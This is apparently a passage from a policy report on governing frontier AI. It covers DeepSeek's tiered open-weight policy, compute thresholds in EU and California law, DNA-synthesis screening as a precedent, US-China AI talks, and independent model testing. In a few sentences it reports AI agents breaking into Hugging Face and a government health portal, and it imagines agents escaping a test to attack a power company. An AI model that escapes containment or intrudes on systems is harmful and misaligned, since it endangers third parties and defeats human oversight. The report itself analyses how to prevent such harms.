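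The reply also fails to justify the boundary between L2 and L3. Suppose DeepSeek's model scores 72 and the best closed model improves from 70 to 80. DeepSeek's model drops from L3 to L2, so DeepSeek no longer needs to document a safety margin. But publishing the model would add as much to an attacker's options as before, because attackers still can't download the closed model, and its developer can filter requests and ban accounts. At this boundary, the comparison with closed models shows only how far DeepSeek has advanced, not how much harm publication would add.

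Other companies' policies can make this worse. OpenAI considers rivals' models when it judges its own safeguards, so a strong open-weight release from DeepSeek could lead OpenAI to relax them. If OpenAI releases a stronger closed model, DeepSeek's next model could fall into a lower tier of DeepSeek's own policy. Each company could follow its own policy and still make the other's less demanding. After DeepSeek released V3.2, the publication Transformer expressed concern about a similar argument, that if dangerous models are going to exist anyway, one more makes little difference.

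Applying the red-line analysis to every open-weight release would remove most of this weakness. DeepSeek could still consider what rivals have published when it weighed the risks, but it could not use that as a reason to skip the analysis. For a model far below the red line, a short analysis would be enough.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813 shows why such a rule is needed. Concordia AI found the model below the best open-weight models in every risk area it tested. If DeepSeek accepted those findings, the model would fall into L1 in every area, and its weights would not need the committee's approval. The same assessment found that the model broke safety rules much more often without guardrails. Under the new policy, earlier releases by Moonshot and Z.ai would determine how closely DeepSeek had to examine that result.

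### What openness gives back

DeepSeek argues that open weights speed up research, help the economy and allow outsiders to inspect how a model behaves. The argument about inspection is especially strong for Chinese developers, because outsiders can test published weights even when the company discloses little. Researchers can also repeat each other's tests on the same model, whereas the developer of a hosted model can change it between tests.

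Outside tests of this sort make promises easier to check, because anyone with enough computing power might disprove a company's claim that its model is safe. But tests that begin after the model's release come too late to prevent it. A developer that gave evaluators the weights a few weeks early would keep much of the benefit of outside scrutiny and could still decide not to release them.

Defenders can use open weights too. An organisation that has suffered an attack can run a model on its own machines and analyse the evidence without sending confidential data to another company. It also doesn't depend on a provider whose filters might wrongly flag an investigation as an attack. Hugging Face used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 for defence after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, and it did not have to tell Z.ai about the attack or get its approval for the work.

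DeepSeek includes such benefits in its assessment, noting that open weights let security teams run models locally and help the open-source community build new safety tools. The gain could be large in cybersecurity, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it both require the skill to find it. Whether defenders or attackers gain more from a release depends partly on timing. If security teams get the model two weeks before everyone else, they can find and repair some flaws first, so a staged release is more useful than simply choosing between open and closed.

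This argument is weaker for biology, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software patch. The benefits of openness in one risk area therefore can't offset the dangers in another, so DeepSeek's decision to classify each area separately makes sense.

### What other Chinese developers have done

Actualno reports that Alibaba and Tencent released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber capabilities to make them less useful for attacks. This measure suits open weights better than guardrails do, because the reduction stays with the model when someone downloads it, unlike a filter on a server.

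Removing a skill from a model has two drawbacks. Someone who has the weights can try to train the skill back in, so the developer's promise is worth only as much as the effort this takes. The removal can also hurt defenders, who may need the skill to find flaws in their own systems. Alibaba's Qwen is among the world's most downloaded open-weight model families, so both the protection and the loss could affect many users.

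Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks but intended to publish the full model eventually. Of these measures, only DeepSeek's policy might let a developer keep a model's weights private indefinitely, though Exame found that DeepSeek had not announced the closure of any specific model.

The policy departed from what DeepSeek's founder had reportedly told investors. In July 2026, according to Russian accounts cited in AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, Liang Wenfeng called open source an unshakeable principle and said the company would open even its most powerful models. These are second-hand reports of a private meeting, so his exact words are uncertain. But if they are roughly right, DeepSeek made its unconditional promise of openness conditional within five months, though no law required the change.

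Liu doubts that companies will strictly enforce their own rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests. This conflict is easy to foresee for DeepSeek, which became famous through downloads. If it withheld a model's weights for safety reasons, customers who run its models on their own machines would have reason to switch to a rival that still published its best weights. But withholding the weights would also let DeepSeek charge for access to the hosted model, so it could keep a model closed for commercial reasons and say it did so for safety. This is another argument for publishing the red-line analysis.

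The Chinese government has not settled whether developers should release the weights of risky models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) examines a speech that Xi Jinping gave in July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xi called for encouraging open source, then for stronger awareness of risk and for AI that is secure and controllable. Some observers took the first call as official support for open weights whatever the risks, but Webster thinks Beijing wants both openness and security and has not decided how to balance them. Until it does, a Chinese developer that withholds a model's weights and a rival that publishes an equally capable model can both cite the speech in their defense.

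## Do rules with size thresholds catch new developers?

A law can bind companies that have made no voluntary commitments, so it could in principle cover a developer such as DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments. To decide which developers to cover, most lawmakers in Europe and the United States assumed there would be only a few leading ones. They set a threshold, usually an amount of training compute, and put the heaviest duties on developers above it.

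### Where the lines are

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that training compute appealed to lawmakers because it correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model and is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. The largest training runs also cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. Caputo adds that regulators could see which companies were scaling up by tracking chips and energy.

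| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as the Commission's guidelines interpret it | About 10^23 FLOP | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP | Also test the model, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents |
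| California's SB 53, large developers | More than 10^26 FLOP, and revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Also publish and follow a safety framework |

A model above the EU's 10^25 threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer can argue that it does not, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists what the Commission may consider, including the model's size, its test results and whether at least 10,000 registered businesses use it. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model that the threshold does not catch. The threshold is a proxy for a capability test that closely resembles the Seoul definition of a frontier model.

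SB 53 gives California officials no such power to designate a model. They can recommend new definitions, but the legislature has to adopt them. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same two thresholds as SB 53. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation counts three states with laws on frontier safety frameworks.

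### Testing the thresholds on Chinese models

With 37 billion parameters in use and 14.8 trillion tokens, the rule of six operations per parameter per token puts DeepSeek-V3's training compute at

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek V3's training compute is a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a thirtieth of the threshold in California's SB 53. SB 53 also counts compute used for later reinforcement learning, but turning V3 into R1 took only about 5 percent as many GPU-hours as training V3, so R1 is below both thresholds too.

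V3 matched GPT-4o in DeepSeek's tests. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimate that GPT-4o was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU therefore presumes that GPT-4o poses systemic risk, but it does not presume this about V3. To impose the same duties on V3, the Commission would have to justify designating it as posing systemic risk.

Later Chinese models fall on different sides of the EU threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took less than 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below both the EU's and California's thresholds. Its speculative estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would be above the EU's threshold but below California's.

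The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much training text would put DeepSeek's V4, Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Z.ai's GLM-5.3 over each threshold.

| Parameters in use per token | Tokens needed to pass 10^25 FLOP | Tokens needed to pass 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 40 billion | 42 trillion | 417 trillion |
| 50 billion | 33 trillion | 333 trillion |
| 100 billion | 17 trillion | 167 trillion |

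A model with 100 billion parameters in use would cross the EU threshold with slightly more training text than V3 had, while one with 40 billion would need almost three times as much as V3. Any of the three could therefore be on either side of the EU threshold, depending on its design. Probably none of them is above California's. To reach that threshold, even a model with 100 billion parameters in use would need more than half of the roughly 300 trillion tokens of usable text thought to exist, unless its developer reused text or used a lot of compute for reinforcement learning. Outsiders can count an open-weight model's parameters, but they usually have to rely on the developer for the number of tokens.

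### Why capable models slip under

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that training compute is becoming a worse measure of how dangerous a model is. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming. Training it almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP. Reasoning models also do better when they have longer to work on an answer, and the extra compute this uses is not part of training compute.

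Lawmakers also have to decide which compute to count. Developers restart failed training runs and use one model to write training text for another, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a law could include or exclude the compute this uses. If two states choose differently, a model could be above the threshold in only one of them. A developer near the threshold would have a reason to choose the most favourable counting method.

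Distillation makes compute thresholds harder to apply. If MiniMax trained its models on millions of Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges, it benefited from the compute Anthropic used to train Claude, but an ordinary count of MiniMax's training compute would not include it.

### Why the number above the line keeps growing

A fixed threshold also has the opposite problem of covering more developers every year, as more of them can afford to train models above it. Kumar and Manning estimated how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028.

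They started with the total computing power used for AI. In their historical data, training compute grew 6.3-fold a year, while another forecast put growth in total AI compute at 3.4-fold. They gave the second figure three times as much weight, which gave a combined rate of about 4.1-fold a year. They then assumed that developers would use 40 percent of this compute to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the following two years.

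Finally, Kumar and Manning divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90 percent of it, and those in the next tenfold range down used about 9 percent. They assumed that this pattern would continue. They let the largest model's share vary, mostly between 5 and 50 percent, and ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives the median and, in brackets, the range that contained 90 percent of results.

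| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The model's ranges contained every actual count from 2020 to 2023, but Kumar and Manning had fitted the model to data that included those years, so this is weaker support than a correct forecast would be. Their database leaves out less prominent models, which makes the forecast too low, but it also includes models that developers offer only in China, where neither EU nor American rules would apply.

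The forecast also counts models rather than companies. As of mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. They came from twelve companies, an average of nearly three each. At that ratio, 165 models would come from 60 companies, or from fewer if the established companies released more models each.

Kumar and Manning warn that this growth could overwhelm regulators and burden many developers. If models above a certain level are dangerous, though, the law should cover every company that builds one, however many there are. But 10^25 FLOP does not mark a fixed level of danger. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2025 would take less than 4 × 10^23 in 2028. By then the EU would presume systemic risk for many unremarkable models, while an efficient developer could reproduce the dangerous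 models of 2025 with far less compute than the threshold.

Regulators could instead raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that this rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which a regulator could plan for.

But this rule would have missed V3. A tenth of GPT-4o's training compute is 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than V3 took. Under this rule, one company's spending can also change other companies' duties. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would raise the threshold to 5 × 10^25 and exempt Qwen3-Max, even though Qwen3-Max would be no less dangerous. DeepSeek's tiers for publishing weights have the same weakness, since they also depend on how a model compares with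 its rivals.

### Should the law measure the company instead?

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), Bommasani and colleagues compare four things that a law could measure. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold.

| Measure | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Small companies can build influential models |
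| The cost | Training compute | Algorithms improve quickly, and compute does not show how people use a model |
| The model | Results of tests for cyberattack skills | Results come only after training, and experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | Numbers come only after release, and developers of open models may not know them |

Bommasani and colleagues use DeepSeek as their example against thresholds based on company size. They write that it showed that "small entities can develop hugely influential and potentially risky foundation models". Even Anthropic and OpenAI are small by some ordinary business measures, such as headcount. A rule based on company size could also cover a huge firm in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Bommasani and colleagues would use training compute at most as an easy first filter. They find test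 results and impact more promising, but not yet practical.

Three months later, California nevertheless included a revenue threshold in SB 53, though it applies only to the extra duties and only in combination with a compute threshold. A newcomer can easily fall below it. Moonshot's regular sales were running at about $300 million a year in June 2026, so it would probably not have had to publish a safety framework that year even if it had trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. Its sales have since risen sharply, but the threshold is based on revenue in the previous calendar year, a delay that matters most for companies growing as fast as AI developers do.

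Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in July 2025, still want the law to apply to companies rather than to individual models. Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that the leading companies change much more slowly than their models. A law aimed at the company can also cover dangers that no single model creates, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm or sabotage by an employee. Nobody would have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one, because the company could report regularly on everything it is developing.

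They also give a reason to be careful with the test-based thresholds that Bommasani and colleagues find promising. If a dangerous result brings a company under the law, the company has an incentive not to run the test. This would be a particular problem with Chinese developers, which already publish very few test results.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Bommasani and colleagues mainly warn against general business measures that ignore how AI companies work, but spending on AI research is specific to the industry. That spending also includes the salaries and failed experiments that DeepSeek left out of its $5.6 million figure for V3.

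DeepSeek might have been below the sample threshold when it released R1. SemiAnalysis estimated that buying and running its servers, which a hedge fund also used, cost about $2.5 billion. Spread over three years, even the full amount comes to less than $1 billion a year. After raising about $15 billion in 2026, DeepSeek could be well above the threshold. But an American regulator would find it hard to check the accounts of a private Chinese company, and much easier to count the parameters in a model it has published.

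Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge a more serious objection. If models well behind the frontier can help people make biological weapons, a law that covers only the biggest spenders will miss many of the companies whose models pose that risk. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" for regulating risks behind the frontier. They suggest a separate set of rules for those companies if there are few enough of them, and heavy investment in defences if there are too many. They would also consider limits on who may possess powerful models, but they worry about personal liberty and doubt that such limits would work without international cooperation.

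### Chinese developers and the EU's code

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers can sign it to show how they comply with the AI Act. The Commission promises those who sign less paperwork and focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the code.

No major Chinese developer has signed the EU code. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first signatories in August 2025. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, while xAI had signed only the safety chapter. The list did not include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax or 01.AI, so none of the three Chinese companies that signed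 the Seoul commitments had signed the code. Meta was not on the list either.

The major Chinese developers also did not sign a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, according to *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (Zhang, 2026). The only Chinese company Zhang found among the code's roughly 190 signatories was the computer maker Lenovo.

A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). These powers apply to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. Unlike China's registration rules, the Act counts offering a model for direct download as placing it on the market.

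The AI Office sent its first requests for information in the last full week of August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety and about twenty had received questions about copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission at first named neither the companies nor their countries, as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) noted. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), Virkkunen confirmed in October that several Chinese companies were among them but did not say which.

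Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the copyright questions went to developers that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. A developer far below 10^25 FLOP could receive these questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their safety duties. The EU can therefore question a company like DeepSeek even about an efficient model such as V3, but it can ask much less about bioweapons or cyberattacks unless it designates the model as having systemic risk.

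A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a small developer can be fined a larger share of its turnover than OpenAI. A company with a turnover of €250 million, for example, could be fined up to 6 percent of it.

In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This threat is much weaker against open weights than against a hosted model, because downloaded copies would stay in use after a recall. But open weights make the Commission's power to evaluate models easier to use, because its evaluators can download and test a model without the developer's help.

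How seriously a Chinese developer takes these powers will depend partly on how much it wants European customers. Zhang reports that European companies are moving some of their work to Chinese models, which are cheap and can run on a company's own machines, and that Siemens has built Alibaba's Qwen into its software. Alibaba therefore has European business to lose. A developer that only publishes weights and has no office or paying customers in Europe has much less reason to answer the AI Office. Zhang also thinks that Chinese developers that commit to the European market could run into their own government's limits on sending frontier model weights abroad.

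## Can norms made for a few companies be extended to many?

Companies that make synthetic DNA have spent seventeen years trying to extend a safety norm from a few firms to a growing industry. They assemble DNA to match sequences that customers send. Most customers do ordinary biological research, but someone could order parts of a dangerous virus. In 2006 a reporter from The Guardian had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) from EBRC, a research consortium for engineering biology.

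### Five DNA makers and their competitors

In 2009 five leading DNA makers, which by their own estimate had about 80 percent of the world's capacity, founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). In their founding statement, ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, they each promised to compare every order with a database of regulated pathogens, check who the customer was and keep records for eight years. They also reserved the right to refuse suspicious orders and report them. Like the Seoul hosts, the IGSC began with the firms that mattered most and invited others to follow.

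Other companies did follow, and by 2022 the consortium had 23 members. Before joining, a company had to show that it could screen orders, but EBRC notes that the consortium did not require retesting afterwards. Yassif, of the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), also puts the members' market share at about 80 percent and infers that roughly one order in five goes unscreened. If this and the earlier estimate are both right, the eighteen additional members only kept pace with growth outside the group, but Yassif's figure may simply repeat the earlier one. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) claims only that members have the majority of world capacity.

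Membership also made little difference in a practical test. Students ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, on behalf of an organisation that does no laboratory work, and gave an office as the delivery address. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024), 36 of the 38 companies shipped several fragments.

| | Companies tested | Shipped fragments |
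|---|---|---|
| IGSC members | 13 | 12 (92%) |
| Non-members | 25 | 24 (96%) |

The students then showed that standard techniques could assemble such parts into an infectious virus. Each company had supplied only part of the virus and couldn't see what the others were sending. But one company recognised the hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval, so the others could have done better. Nearly every firm that had agreed to the norm failed the test, so recruiting the non-members would probably have changed little.

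Precautions also put careful companies at a disadvantage. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack writes that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally forces a company to turn customers away, and that a competitor that skips it may win the order. Gammack's company makes DNA and already screens, so he would benefit from a law that required his rivals to screen too. Still, his account fits the cartel model, in which a rival can exploit other companies' restraint.

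Benchtop synthesisers, a newer kind of machine, print DNA in the customer's laboratory, so no company receives an order it could check. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* concludes that screening by sellers is still useful but no longer enough, because more of the synthesis now happens elsewhere.

### How governments used their money

The American government first issued voluntary guidance for DNA sellers in 2010. In 2024 it used its position as a major funder of biology to introduce a framework under which researchers with federal money could buy DNA only from companies that publicly declared they followed it. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025) lists the companies' five other duties: screen orders, check customers, report illegitimate orders, keep records and protect data. The framework reached any company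 that wanted customers with federal grants, even if it hadn't joined the IGSC or signed an international text.

One weakness the framework shared with the Seoul commitments was that companies assessed themselves. EBRC found that they had no way to measure how well their screening worked. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the planned rules also initially covered sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the units of DNA) and would have lowered that minimum to 50 in October 2026. Only this second stage would have required sellers to look for short pieces that a customer could join into something dangerous.

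On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the framework with a much stricter policy. It applies to every order of 50 nucleotides or more, and sellers must use screening software that the standards agency NIST has verified. NIST will also send test orders to find weaknesses. A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* welcomes the policy but points out that it doesn't cover privately funded buyers. *A risk-based framework* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

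A seller that serves both groups may find it easier to screen everyone. Similarly, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign companies may adopt American screening rules to keep access to the American market. A company with only private or foreign customers has no such reason to screen.

International standards have helped less. In 2024 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 20688-2, the first globally negotiated technical standard for screening DNA orders. Willing companies and governments can use it as a guide to good screening, but no country has to adopt it. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes countries as still divided into those with binding rules, those with guidance or voluntary standards, and those with none of these.

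A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would close the remaining American gap. It would direct the Commerce Department to make all gene synthesis providers screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The industry, which first wrote its own protocol, is now asking Congress for a compulsory one.

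### Where the comparison with AI fails

A DNA seller can check each order and refuse one customer without affecting the rest, so if it makes a mistake, one customer gets one batch. A developer that publishes a model's weights, however, makes one decision for every future user, and if that decision is a mistake, anyone can have a permanent copy of the model.

The new American rule for benchtop DNA synthesisers has no good equivalent for open weights, although the two seem a closer match because both are used where the supplier can't see what is being done. A manufacturer can build a synthesiser that won't print DNA without permission, and few laboratories could rebuild it to remove that restriction, whereas anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

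DNA screeners also start with lists of known pathogens. These lists are imperfect, and AI is making them less reliable by helping people redesign dangerous sequences so they no longer resemble the originals. Still, two companies with the same list will flag many of the same orders. AI developers have no common list of unacceptable test results, so two companies can test similar models and reach opposite decisions.

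Funding is also a weaker means of influence for AI. A government could refuse to buy AI from developers that don't publish safety tests, which might influence a company that wants public contracts. It would have little effect on DeepSeek's Chinese customers or on people who download its models for free.

The precedent is therefore more encouraging about buyers and verified tests than about voluntary membership. It also took fifteen years to get from the first industry protocol to the first American purchasing rule, and the version with independent verification does not come into full force until October 2027.

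### More signatures

The simplest way to extend the Seoul commitments is to persuade more companies to sign them. But the number of signatories stayed at twenty through the next two summits, in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026.

In Paris, China's government signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that the United States and the UK refused to sign. In New Delhi, companies made new voluntary commitments to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These aims are useful, but they don't require a company to set a danger threshold or to stop when a model reaches it. Over the same period, the strongest promise made in Seoul gained no new adherents.

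The UK and South Korea can still offer a newcomer recognition from outside the United States. This matters for Chinese developers. Chinese state media objected to Amodei's plan partly because American companies would write the rules. The UK can also offer expertise. Its AI Security Institute already tests Chinese models after release, and a developer that shared a model before release could learn about a serious flaw in time to fix it.

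DeepSeek now has less reason to refuse to sign the Seoul text. Its December 2026 policy already contains most of the text's commitments, so signing would add fewer obligations than it would have in 2024. DeepSeek would still have to explain how it chose its red lines, which it currently keeps internal, and withhold a model if it couldn't reduce an intolerable risk, even if a rival had published a similar model.

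The DNA companies' experience suggests that a longer list needs better checks. The IGSC tested companies when they joined and then trusted them to comply, while the Seoul hosts don't test signatories at all. At least eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had no published safety framework in December 2025, yet they appear on the list beside those that did. The UK could show next to each name whether the company has published a framework and when it last reported on it, so that newcomers would get some credit for keeping their promises as well as for making them. EBRC recommended a public list of this kind for DNA sellers, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was already maintaining one.

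### Separate promises that each side recognises

Chinese developers might find it easier to keep their own text and have others recognise it. Under mutual recognition, each side accepts the other's checks as good enough. For example, a Chinese developer could have its model tested in Beijing or Shanghai, and European regulators could accept the results instead of asking for the same tests again.

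This route could reach almost every important Chinese developer, because most have already signed the Chinese AI Safety Commitments. But the commitments include no rules for what a company must do after a bad test result, so recognising them as they stand would give a developer credit for testing a dangerous model even if it then released it. The two sides would first have to agree on a limit for each severe risk and on what a developer must do if a model exceeds it.

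They would also need someone to check the work. China's AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country abroad, is the obvious negotiator. Singer and colleagues describe it as a coalition of existing institutions whose leaders have credibly claimed government support. It includes Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. Because the association is a network, the government doesn't have to choose one institution over the others. But it doesn't seem set up to test models, so a foreign regulator could not treat its approval as a test result.

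Other Chinese institutions could do that part. Shanghai AI Laboratory has used British evaluation software, so its results may already be fairly comparable with British ones. The two countries' institutes could test the same open-weight model separately and compare their findings before relying on each other's work. If one found that the model helped amateurs with pathogens and the other didn't, they would learn where their methods differ, with little risk to diplomatic relations.

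This arrangement benefits newcomers because one set of tests would count in several markets. The benefit is largest for companies like Alibaba that have European business customers, and small for developers that only publish weights and have no foreign revenue to protect.

### What the United States and China have agreed

An agreement between the US and Chinese governments could cover companies that would never sign anything voluntarily. By September 2026, negotiators from the two countries were discussing AI in their trade talks, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026)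 reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House wrote of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government wrote of AI. The difference is probably harmless in a statement this general, but it would matter more in a binding text, because someone might argue that a rule about superintelligence didn't apply to today's models.

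The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the plan in more detail in November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. Pre-release testing is also central to the Seoul commitments, so this part of the dialogue could eventually affect what companies do.

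The incident channel has a narrower purpose. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, China might take this for a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who argues that it is unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case. OpenAI's agents have already broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government health data portal.

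But a government can only pass on warnings it has received. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, said both countries would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. Triolo suggested that an agent's unauthorised access to websites could be a trigger, whereas Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutting down. The Hugging Face attack would count under Triolo's trigger if it crossed the border, but might not under Chan's.

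American reporting rules would miss many newcomers. California's SB 53 requires incident reports only for models above its compute threshold, and models like DeepSeek's V3 are far below it. If every country relied on a rule like this, incident reports would mostly cover the largest companies and reveal very little about the efficient developers trailing them.

By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met again two days later in Shenzhen. The state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China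 Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further, reporting an agreement on "minimum guardrails". This would be an important step if an official text confirmed it, but the report does not describe the guardrails, and the White House had not yet published its own account of the meeting when Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* appeared.

The documented results are therefore a dialogue and a plan for a warning channel, neither of which places a duty on a developer. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support, and Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. The leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness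 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

On 29 September, four days after the Washington announcement, the American companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The auditors could make it stronger than the 2023 White House commitments, which mostly left companies to report on themselves.

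The accord is still a norm for a few companies, all six of them American. A White House official can invite six chief executives to a ceremony much faster than two governments can agree on what counts as an incident, because the accord leaves out everyone who would be hard to persuade. It may reduce the pressure that the leading American companies put on one another, but it gives DeepSeek or Moonshot no new reason to change.

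### Testing without permission

Outside testers don't need a developer's agreement to test a model whose weights are public. The UK's institute tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro this way, and Fangcun tested V4.1 Flash without special access from DeepSeek. Testers can therefore examine models from newcomers that have signed nothing and may not answer letters, though those companies can still reject the criticism.

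Results from several AI institutes would be more convincing if they used some of the same tests. The American DNA programme offers an example. NIST developed a set of sequences that a seller can run through its screening system, and an independent body then confirms the result. EBRC also recommended comparing sellers across the industry to find where they disagree about the same sequence. AI institutes could likewise compare their judgements of the same model.

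Institutes would have to keep part of the test secret. If the questions became public, developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a list of dangerous biology questions might help an attacker. DNA screeners face a similar dispute over databases of dangerous sequences, because wider access improves screening but also spreads sensitive knowledge. Institutes could publish the method and results but withhold the questions, although outsiders would then have to trust the institutes more.

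Independent tests done after a release come too late to stop it, but their results can affect the next one, particularly if business customers and cloud providers read them before choosing a model. A poor result might hurt a careless newcomer more than breaking a promise that few customers had heard of. A careful newcomer without the reputation of OpenAI or Google would benefit from a good result, which gives it a reason to cooperate with testers before release.

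Testing without permission may become less useful for the most dangerous models. DeepSeek says in its policy that it may withhold the weights of such models, which would hinder attackers but also testers. Outsiders could still send requests to the hosted model, but they couldn't remove its guardrails or examine its weights without DeepSeek's help. Testing without permission works best for models that a developer considers safe enough to publish, so the rest would still require an agreement on early access.

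### Duties on suppliers and hosts

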